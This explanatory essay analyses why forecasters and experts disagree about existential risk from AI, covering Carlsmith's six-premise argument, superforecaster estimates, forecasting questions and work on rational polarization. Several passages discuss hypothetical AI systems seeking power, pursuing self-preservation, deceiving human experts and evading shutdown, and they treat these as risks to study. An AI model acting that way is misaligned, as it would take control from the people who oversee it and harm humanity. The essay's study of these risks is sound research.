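More evidence will be available by the end of 2030, though one outcome could be much stronger evidence than the other. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find the abilities needed for autonomous replication, and the median member of the concerned group gave 25%. Finding those abilities would favour the concerned group's forecast by a factor of 25, while not finding them would favour the skeptics' by a factor of only 1.3, so the skeptics could be right on this and several similar questions without gaining much of an advantage.

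The Institute can also use the 2030 results to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. The participants' estimates may not change as they predicted. In 2023 the concerned group mostly expected particular AI policies to make very little difference to their estimates, yet by the end of the study a few of them had lowered theirs substantially because of political attention to AI.

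## Do they disagree about the philosophical premises of the argument?

A low estimate of AI risk doesn't show whether someone doubts that powerful AI is coming, that it would seek power, or that losing power to it would be so bad. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to separate these judgements in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Other people could then give their own probabilities for the same premises.

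### Six premises and their product

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. The letters stand for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, as *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, an online summary, explains. Such a system outperforms people at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands how having power would help it succeed. The premises, which concern the period up to 2070, are roughly these:

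1. *Timelines.* It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. *Incentives.* People will have strong reasons to build and use them (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. *High-impact failures.* Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, over $1 trillion in total (65%).
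5. *Disempowerment.* This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1%. They give a 21% chance that the first three premises are all true and a 5.4% chance that the first five are, so the last premise hardly changes the result.

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, responded with their own estimates. They included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Open Philanthropy also paid for a later exercise, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report. The superforecasters first gave their estimates individually, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final revisions in May 2023.

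| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 64% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

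The reviewers' columns cover the ten who gave a figure for each of the first five premises. Wallace gave none for the sixth.

### Where the estimates part

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his figure. But if all three are true, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%, about a fiftieth as much. Three factors multiply to give this difference: 8 from the premise about disempowerment, 2.6 from the one about high-impact failures and 2.4 from the one about catastrophe.

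The last premise depends most on values, but it explains only a small part of the gap. The product of the superforecasters' medians is about 0.2%. Using Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise would raise it to 0.5%, a tenth of his total. Most of the gap comes from their confidence that people would contain the damage before losing control.

Some of that confidence may apply only to the period before 2070. The superforecasters' overall estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, but they also gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070.

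The reviewers' medians are much closer to Carlsmith's, but individual reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77% for Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. But he gave the last premise 98%, as high as anyone, so he hardly disagreed with Carlsmith about values.

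Excluding Thorstad's figures, the widest disagreements are about high-impact failures and timelines, where the highest figure is at least nine times the lowest. The highest figure is about five times the lowest for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and about two times the lowest for incentives and catastrophe.

The premises about timelines and incentives are empirical, although the timelines premise contains some vague concepts. Thorstad asked how much a system would have to understand to count as strategically aware, and one superforecaster gave two forecasts because the term could mean two things. This vagueness may also help explain why the superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI.

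The premise that alignment is difficult raises both conceptual and empirical disagreements. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who gave the premise 15%, was wary of how much the argument relied on the idea that an AI has "objectives", which is a conceptual worry. He also thought it might prove easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, which is an empirical question that engineers can answer. Wallace suspected that nobody would be able to build an APS system without first understanding a good deal about its goals. If he is right, the difficulty would mostly delay these systems rather than make them dangerous. His claim is also empirical, but it is hard to test before such systems exist.

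The fourth and fifth premises are mainly forecasts about people. An anonymous reviewer who put the probability of high-impact failures at only 10% expected early accidents to serve as warnings and lead to corrections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who put it at 90%, thought suitable warnings might never come and that governments and companies would respond badly if they did. History provides some evidence of how people respond to warnings, and the next AI accidents will provide more.

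Even the last premise is partly a forecast, because whether humanity's loss of power is a catastrophe depends on what the AIs do afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote a widely read essay series on AI, gave it 50%. He expected uncorrected systems to be only subtly misaligned, which is a prediction, and thought their values might be better than human ones, which is a value judgement. Tarsney, who gave it 80%, thought it plausible that in some of these futures people had wrongly refused to give the AIs power. Each reviewer's single number combines the prediction with the value judgement, so even this exercise doesn't isolate disagreement about values.

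Large disagreements can also arise without a decisive premise. Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, which is more than a hundred times higher. They disagreed most about alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's figure was five times Garfinkel's. Even if they had agreed on that premise, Kokotajlo's product would still have been more than twenty times Garfinkel's.

### Does the list of premises push estimates down?

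Several reviewers objected to the way Carlsmith divided the argument. Giving each of six premises a 90% chance yields an overall probability of only 53%, and people may hesitate to go above 90% for a premise even when the earlier ones, if true, would make it almost certain. Soares, like some of the concerned group in 2023, thought the argument for survival should be the one with the long list of conditions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at 30%, thought Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely.

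In reply to a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that multiplying the probabilities of many stages could mislead people, but he thought that not splitting a claim into stages could hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and as an argument for safety as well as for danger. He acknowledged that this did not deal with every objection, since the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false.

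This last problem affects the reviewers' figures. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, although the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 44%. Lifland's do multiply to 30%, but he put the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35% to 40%, because AI could cause one in ways the six premises don't cover. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their medians for the premises, though part of that difference may come from multiplying different people's medians.

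The division therefore affects the totals, but probably not enough to explain the disagreement. Kokotajlo's total rises by about half when he estimates it directly, while his and Garfinkel's totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The figures for each premise are more useful for finding where people disagree than for calculating the risk.

### Instrumental convergence as a forecast

Carlsmith's third premise relies heavily on instrumental convergence as a reason to expect systems to seek power even when nobody designed them to. Rosenberg and colleagues included two questions about instrumental convergence in the 2023 study.

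On one question, the median skeptic gave a 14% chance that there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models with instrumental goals. The median member of the concerned group gave it a 65% chance.

The other question was about a hypothetical panel of 100 experts, divided equally among evolutionary biology, complex systems research, neuroscience and anthropology. Participants estimated the chance that, in a survey published at the start of 2030, at least 40 of the experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, potentially without limit. The median estimate was 30% among the skeptics and 50% among the concerned group.

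Neither answer would have changed the median participant's risk estimate in either group. Questions about what AI systems can do or have done were more informative. The last two columns show the median value of information as a percentage of its maximum.

| Question, for 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Value, skeptics | Value, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-reviewed examples | 14% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
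| Agreement by the panel | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A leading model can keep deceiving human experts | 5% | 15% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |

A median of zero means that at least half of the group would not change their estimates, though others might. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.15% if the four examples appeared and 0.10% if they did not, so some skeptics expected the result to matter.

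Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the wording was at fault, since both groups had identified instrumental convergence as important to the risk. The wording was certainly poor, because four papers about small, harmless models would satisfy the first question. Participants also had only about ten minutes for each of these two forecasts. Gus, a skeptic, thought more papers of this kind would just make people cautious and unwilling to trust AI to act independently.

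The answer to the panel question would be "yes" even if 60 of the 100 experts rejected the claim. Evolutionary biologists and anthropologists also study animals and people, while the dispute is about systems that engineers train. Natural selection shaped animals to survive, so a skeptic could accept that most intelligent animals protect themselves and still doubt that an AI would.

However, the better results for the other questions do not show that instrumental convergence was a crux. The replication question, which did best, was about what AI systems can do, whereas instrumental convergence is about what they would try to do. A model might be able to copy itself and evade shutdown but do so only when told to. The shutdown question is closer to the premise because it requires an AI to have sought power, and it was worth less than half a percent of the maximum to either group.

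On the deception question, the same evidence can move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If a leading model could deceive human experts over a long period, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.22%, about twice as high as otherwise, while the concerned group's would be 18%, compared with 21% otherwise. A demonstration could lead skeptics to take the premise more seriously but reassure some of the concerned group, for example because the experts would have caught the problem.

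The method could also miss a premise that someone was almost certain about, because the organisers calculated the risk after a "no" instead of asking for it. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20%, is 95% sure that the four examples will appear, and would fall to 5% if they did not. To be consistent, this person should give 20.8% after a "yes". If they round that to 20%, the calculation also gives 20% after a "no", and the question appears worthless even though a "no" would lower their estimate to 5%.

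Rounding cannot explain the result for someone who gave the examples only a 65% chance, as the median member of the concerned group did. With the other figures unchanged, a "yes" would have to raise that person's estimate to 28%, which is hard to overlook. The concerned group probably considered these examples weak evidence, but the score does not measure how much their estimates depended on the premise itself.

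People can also accept instrumental convergence without giving a high estimate of the risk. One skeptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, but expected its training to have given it human values. This skeptic disagrees with the concerned group about which goals an AI would have when it took over, and asking them whether AI seeks power would not reveal that disagreement.

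### What the definition of catastrophe left out

The 2023 study had no counterpart to Carlsmith's sixth premise, that it would be a catastrophe for humanity to lose control permanently. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an extreme and lasting collapse, so participants never had to decide whether they accepted that premise. If AIs took all power and kept eight billion people comfortable, the answer to the main question would be "no", whether someone found that future terrible or welcome.

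The organisers' definition of existential catastrophe also excluded the case in which every human being chose to become a digital entity, even though biological humans would then cease to exist. Philosophers disagree about whether a digital copy of a person is that person. A forecaster who thinks it is not could regard this event as the death of everyone alive, but would have to leave it out of the forecast.

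With a fixed definition, the groups were forecasting the same event, so their forecasts could be compared. They ended far apart on a question that left values out, which shows that a very large gap can arise without a difference in values. But the study could not show whether the groups also disagreed about values. Participants were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but they had to answer with a year, so anyone who thought displacement would be good could say so only in a comment.

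The definition can also make forecasters seem less worried when they have only changed their view of which bad outcome is likely. The participant who went from 65% to 55% after moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover might have given the same forecast as before if the question had been about humanity losing control.

Carlsmith's premises give a rough idea of how much a disagreement about values could add. His figures make permanent disempowerment about ten times as likely as the superforecasters' figures do. The ratio rises to about 25 after the last premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The skeptics in the 2023 study might not differ in the same way, but a study that counts only deaths and collapse can miss a difference of this size.

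### Do public debates turn on values?

Koçak and colleagues analyzed podcast interviews and traced disagreement about existential risk mainly to causes and forecasts rather than values. Their analysis did not depend on a definition fixed beforehand, since guests could argue about anything they liked. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 study points the same way, but it is weak support because it left values out of its main question.

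Their method can detect a clash of values. They also applied it to arguments about AI and human relationships, where values and definitions played a much larger part. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagreed about AI companions. Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's evidence that users felt less lonely, but he questioned whether feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. The language models classified every difference between the two as one of values, including one that a speaker had left unstated.

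The contrast between the topics may come partly from the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues compared. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concluded that permanent control is impossible. Both are claims about what will or can happen, so most of the reasons for them will be facts, forecasts and causes. A conclusion about whether AI companions are good for people needs a value judgement. If the researchers had compared answers to whether humanity should ever let AI replace it, they might have found far more disagreement about values.

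Values are also the easiest premises to miss in a transcript. Across all topics, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions unstated, compared with about 9% of their claims about current facts and 5% of their forecasts. These percentages include only the unstated premises that the language models inferred. The models added whatever premises each argument needed, on the assumption that the speaker was trying to be coherent. If they wrongly inferred that two speakers shared a value, the results would omit a real disagreement.

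The line between concepts and causes is also unclear. One of Yampolskiy's premises is that guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models labelled this a causal claim, but it could just as well be a definition, since it specifies what he requires before he will call a system safe. If the models often classified such premises as causal, some of the 40% of root disagreements they attributed to causes are conceptual.

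The sample is also smaller than the number of comparisons suggests. The researchers started with 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and compared nearly every optimistic one with every pessimistic one, making 9,182 pairs. The models judged that in 82% of these pairs, one person could not hold both conclusions. Because each conclusion appears in about a hundred pairs, an unusual argument from one guest can count many times. All the guests appeared on the same podcast, which favours scientific and technical subjects. Two human coders checked the arguments that the models had extracted for a sample of thirty speakers, but this check does not make the guests more representative.

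Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. This is useful evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI simply care more about human survival. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups would agree about a future in which people survived but no longer controlled anything.

### Agreement about what to do

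People with very different forecasts sometimes have similar views about when a danger is unacceptable. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". The organisers did not ask the other participants whether they agreed.

People who agree that both figures are too high may still disagree about how much to give up to reduce them. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means an average of 48 million deaths, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. Safety tests that cost a few billion dollars would be worth it at either figure if they reduced the risk much. Stopping AI research for decades, and doing without the medicines it might have produced, could be worth it at 25% but not at 1%.

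## Why did exchanging arguments not bring agreement?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people cannot agree to disagree. His theorem makes it puzzling that 22 thoughtful people argued for eight weeks and ended almost as far apart as they began. The theorem assumes that both people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. It also assumes that their current estimates are common knowledge, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

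Suppose that two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both start with a 10% estimate that a new AI system is dangerous. Each runs a separate test that raises an alarm for 75% of dangerous systems and 25% of safe ones. Ada's test raises an alarm, so her odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9 and her estimate rises to 25%. Ben's test does not, so his odds fall to a third of what they were and his estimate drops to 3.6%. They then tell each other only their estimates, from which each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so both return to 10%.

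Aumann's proof also covers less tidy cases. If the estimates are common knowledge, Ada and Ben both know that the real situation belongs to some set of possible situations. Throughout that set, Ada's estimate would be the same number, *a*, and Ben's would be the same number, *b*. Since Ada's estimate would be *a* whatever she had seen, the average probability of danger across the set must be *a*. By the same reasoning, it must also be *b*. If they share a prior, these are the same average, so *a* and *b* are equal.

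Real people rarely meet these conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and doubts that people can easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. In the 2023 study, participants discussed each other's forecasts and reasons on a shared forum, so they largely knew each other's estimates, and the assumption of identical priors is more likely the one that failed. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups believed extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that this species will go on living alongside something smarter.

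The theorem also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning. If Ben believes that Ada misread her test, he learns nothing from her 25%. The two groups did not trust each other's reasoning enough to treat an opponent's estimate as evidence, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

### How agreed evidence can widen a gap

People who agree on how to interpret every new piece of evidence can still move further apart. Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried forecaster puts it at 25%. Both learn of an event and agree that it is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by five. The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%, and the forecaster's go from 1:3 to 5:3, or 62.5%. The gap grows from about 25 percentage points to 62.

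Whether the two forecasters have moved closer depends on the measure. The gap between their log odds (the logarithm of the odds) is still 2.52, because multiplying both sets of odds by five adds the same amount, 0.70 in base 10, to each person's log odds. By the study's own measure, which combines the two gaps, their disagreement is two and a half times as large as before. But the worried forecaster's estimate was 250 times the skeptic's before the event and is only about 125 times it afterwards.

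If more evidence arrives, each piece independent of the others and just as strong, the gap in percentage points keeps widening before it closes:

| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Worried forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 62.5% | 62.0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 89.3% | 86.8 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 97.7% | 86.5 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 99.5% | 61.0 |
| 5 | 75.8% | 99.9% | 24.1 |
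| 6 | 94.0% | 100.0% | 6.0 |

Enough shared evidence does bring the two together, but they need five strong warnings just to return to the gap they started with. Good news would narrow the gap sooner. A single event five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is would lower their estimates to 0.02% and 6.25%, about six percentage points apart.

The 2023 discussion supplied nothing this strong. The skeptics' median odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Evidence that everyone interpreted the same way would have moved both in the same direction. If each side learned something the other already knew, as Ada and Ben did, we would expect small movements towards each other, but news from outside the study explains part of the change.

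### More than one prior

If the two groups differed only in their prior for catastrophe, they should agree about what to expect in a world heading for one. Their conditional forecasts provide a test of this. On the question about autonomous replication, the participants with their groups' median value of information were Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, from the concerned group. Flint gave "yes" a 1% chance, and that answer would have raised Flint's risk estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%. Riley gave "yes" a 55% chance, and it would have raised Riley's estimate from 30% to 35%.

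By Bayes' rule, the chance of a "yes" in a world heading for catastrophe is the overall chance of a "yes" multiplied by the risk after a "yes" and divided by the present risk. That chance is 1.2% for Flint and 64% for Riley. In a world not heading for catastrophe, the chance of a "yes" is 1.0% for Flint and 51% for Riley.

The two therefore agreed fairly well about how much a "yes" should matter, since it would multiply Flint's odds of catastrophe by 1.18 and Riley's by 1.26. But they had very different expectations for the 2020s, both in worlds where catastrophe followed and in worlds where it didn't. Different priors can still explain this if they cover how fast AI develops, what evaluators can detect and much else, but an explanation this flexible fits almost any disagreement. It yields a definite prediction only if researchers ask people directly how likely a piece of evidence would be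 in each kind of world.

### Different readings of the same evidence

On some questions, the participants disagreed about how an event would affect the risk. Both groups were split on whether very fast economic growth would raise or lower the risk. Six of the concerned participants and two of the skeptics thought it would lower the risk, and five in each group thought it would raise the risk. The groups differed much more clearly on whether such growth would happen by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

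The concerned group disagreed among themselves even more about what to conclude if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030. One member would then have put the risk of existential catastrophe at 90% and another at 6%. When members spent about ten minutes on the question, these disasters looked like one of the most alarming possibilities on the list, but when they spent an hour on it, their median estimate was 17%, lower than before they considered the disasters. Such varied interpretations make it hard for any event to produce agreement, but they cannot by themselves explain why one group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

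People with different readings need not be making a mistake. In *Rational Polarization*, Kevin Dorst (2023) argues that rational people can move apart predictably when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. He thinks this often happens when people search their minds for something. Suppose someone looks for a flaw in an opponent's argument. In this invented example, they think it 50% likely that the argument has a flaw, and they have a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. If they find one, they can be certain. If they don't, by the usual rules they should lower their estimate to 33%, but they can't easily tell how well they searched, so they lower it only to 45%. Their overall chance of finding a flaw is 25%, so on average their estimate rises from 50% to 59%.

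The search still made them more accurate on average, lowering their average squared error from 0.25 to 0.18. But when people on both sides examine their opponents' arguments more closely than their own, each person tends to grow more confident in their own side. Dorst proves that a series of steps can predictably polarise a person even though each step is likely to make them more accurate. His experiment supports the polarising effect of such searches, and his simulations show how the searches could produce confirmation bias.

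*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this kind of person would turn down good trades. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some claim is true. Someone who expects to value it at 48 cents on average after seeing tomorrow's evidence should be glad to sell it today for 49. If they refuse, they seem to be ignoring what they already know about their future opinion. The objection matters to the 2023 study because the organisers used the rule that present estimates are averages of later ones to calculate each person's estimate after a "no". Dorst's argument requires giving up that rule when evidence is ambiguous, and many of the events on the organisers' list were ambiguous.

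His theory does not fit what happened during the study, since the groups had eight weeks to find flaws in each other's arguments and their views did not move further apart. It may better explain why they were so far apart beforehand.

### How much was there to learn?

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the participants may have kept disagreeing because they began with different priors and got little new evidence about AI from reading comments and talking. If so, people should change their views when they learn a new fact, but not when they hear a familiar argument again. The revisions that the concerned group made after political news fit this explanation well.

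If the discussion did supply few new facts, however, the lack of movement in participants' views is weaker evidence than the organisers suggest that the dispute extends beyond facts about AI. The organisers reason that people who disagree only about facts should change their minds when they learn new ones, but this applies only if the participants learned some.

Conversation can change minds on other subjects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking with an AI had this effect even when people thought it was human. A conspiracy theory usually concerns something that has already happened, so there may be records that the believer has never seen. No such records exist for an extinction in 2080, so a well-informed opponent can usually offer only another way to think about what everyone already knows.

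A discussion without new objections might even make people more confident. *Deliberation and confidence change* considers someone who is 70% confident that masks reduce the spread of the coronavirus, says so in public, and hears none of the objections they expected. The paper argues that, on plausible assumptions, this person may reasonably become more confident. It also cites experiments in which endorsing a claim made people believe it more. Participants in the 2023 study repeatedly had to defend their forecasts in writing, so a similar effect could have offset some of the changes that good arguments would otherwise have produced. The study had no comparison group that read the arguments without defending a position, so it cannot show whether this happened.

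### Loyalty and wishful thinking

People may also change their minds mainly when those around them do. Each group expected its own kind of expert to influence it much more than the other side's would. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people might follow their peers to belong, or because a change of mind among people whose judgement they trust suggests that important new information has come out. The organisers think the second reason is more likely, but they could not test it. Either way, an argument from the other group would have little effect on people until it had persuaded some of their own group.

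Motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept welcome conclusions more easily than unwelcome ones, is another possible explanation, but nobody knows which conclusion the participants wanted. Someone who works on AI safety has a professional interest in the danger being real, but presumably also wants to be safe from it. A skeptic may want to believe that the world is safe, or may enjoy being harder to frighten than other people. The strongest version of the theory, in which every discussion makes people more extreme, does not fit a study in which all six revisions in the concerned group were downward.

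A study of political beliefs shows how researchers could test for such a bias. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes et al., 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about which people are the most rigid, meaning the least inclined to revise their beliefs to fit evidence. The three hypotheses were that conservatives are the most rigid, that people at both political extremes are, and that left and right do not differ. The researchers ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in all, and the paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", suggests that the results did not clearly favor any of the hypotheses. For a similar study of AI risk, both sides would first have to agree on how much weight the evidence should carry.

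### When the standards themselves are in dispute

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disagreements cannot be resolved by argument. Giving reasons works only when people share enough background beliefs, and enough ways of settling a question, to recognise each other's reasons as reasons. He called disagreements without this shared background "deep". A heated or long-lasting disagreement is not necessarily deep, since people can argue furiously for years about something that a measurement would settle.

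Some participants described their dispute similarly. Gus, a skeptic, had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence but had decided at college that such thought experiments deserve a lot of skepticism. If that was the real disagreement, he wrote, "I doubt we'll sort it out between us". Blake also thought the question was hard to debate productively. He quoted a researcher's remark that researchers in most fields can check a theory by observation or mathematics, but neither is available for AI risk.

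If this is a deep disagreement, more time, better moderators and clearer writing will make no difference, and people will reject an argument because of its type, before considering its individual steps. Some of the skeptics' replies fit this. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that worried readers will find few detailed refutations in their report and many reminders that the distant future is hard to predict, while skeptical readers will find a lot of theory and few specifics about how the danger would arrive.

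But the participants had more common ground than Fogelin's account allows. The concerned group knew that people have often predicted upheaval from technologies that turned out to matter little, and that convincing theories sometimes fail. The skeptics knew that no reference class is perfect and that the world sometimes changes quickly. Both groups said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would count as evidence. They disagreed about how far to trust theory before any such demonstration, which is a narrower problem than having no shared standards.

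Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, a guide for academics, says that adversarial collaboration probably works less well when people disagree about what counts as valid evidence. It says the method can still be worth trying if the two sides can extract some factual claims that both are willing to test. The organisers' search for cruxes was an attempt to find such claims.

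### What would tell the explanations apart

Rosenberg and colleagues, who organised the exchange, say in their 2024 report that they do not know why some people trust long theoretical arguments and others trust reference classes. They suggest that technical knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives all contribute. They conclude that the result raises doubts about how much rational debate can change people's views on AI risk, and about how far explicit arguments produced those views in the first place. A peer-reviewed article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed the report.

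The report's evidence on personality is informal, because nobody gave the participants a personality test. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, which may mean that they were more conscientious. But most of them were superforecasters, who may just have been more used to this kind of work. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience.

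Almost all of the explanations predict that eight weeks of discussion will change little, so the study could not choose between them. Experiments that change one thing at a time could do better:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Ask how likely a finding would be if catastrophe were coming, and if it were not | Both sides give similar answers, and the finding changes their odds by similar factors |
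| Different readings | Show both sides the same finding | They agree on what happened but revise their estimates in different directions |
| Little new evidence | Give half the participants, chosen at random, unpublished results from safety tests | That half moves and the rest do not |
| Deference | Tell half of them that their own peers have changed their estimates | That half follows |
| Motivated reasoning | Present equally long arguments for danger and for safety | People find flaws mainly in the one whose conclusion they dislike |
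| Deep disagreement | Present long arguments about AI and about unrelated subjects | The same people distrust all of them, whatever the conclusion |

The experiments on motivated reasoning and deep disagreement would be especially useful together. A skeptic who rejects a ten-step argument that AI will kill everyone, but accepts a ten-step argument that it cannot, does not distrust long arguments in general. Researchers could test why people follow their peers by describing a case in which the peers changed their estimates because of an arithmetic mistake. People who use their peers as a source of information should ignore the change, while people who want to belong might follow it anyway.

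The explanations can also be true together. Different starting beliefs and a shortage of new facts would be enough to explain how little anyone's views changed in 2023, but they don't explain where those beliefs came from. Loyalty, motive or training could have shaped them long before the project began.

### Do opponents change their minds in other fields?

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents seldom give up their theories either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done so. About a third reported a change of belief, but none thought that the results favoured the other side, and five said that their opponents had not moved far enough. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

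This may be motivated reasoning, but the results of these projects were often mixed, and a mixed result gives nobody a reason to concede. One arbiter who had supervised several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, and thought no result so far had warranted it. The sample is also selective, since only 29 of the 87 people contacted for the survey responded, all from projects that had finished or nearly finished. Philip Tetlock, one of the survey's three authors, has long promoted the method and also worked on the 2023 study of AI risk.

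Some of the scholars did change their minds. One said this was because their team had discovered that a decision it made in analysing its data was partly responsible for the conflict with an existing model. An early collaboration in psychology ended similarly. Gary Latham had found that people perform just as well when someone else sets their goals, and Miriam Erez had found that they do better when they help to set them. In the 1980s they designed experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. They found that much of the conflict came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had simply announced it.

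The tests of theories of consciousness were less decisive. Global workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of unity in a system and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of the two theories agreed on where their predictions differed, and other laboratories then ran the experiments. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted some important predictions of each theory, and the leading supporters of both kept their theories.

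*Keep your enemies close*, an article in favour of the method, describes it as opponents developing tests of their competing hypotheses together. The participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk wrote tests, in the form of questions about 2030, but they could not run an experiment to get the answers. Latham and Erez, by contrast, resolved their dispute by collecting new data, and there is no reason to think that eight more weeks of discussion would have resolved it.
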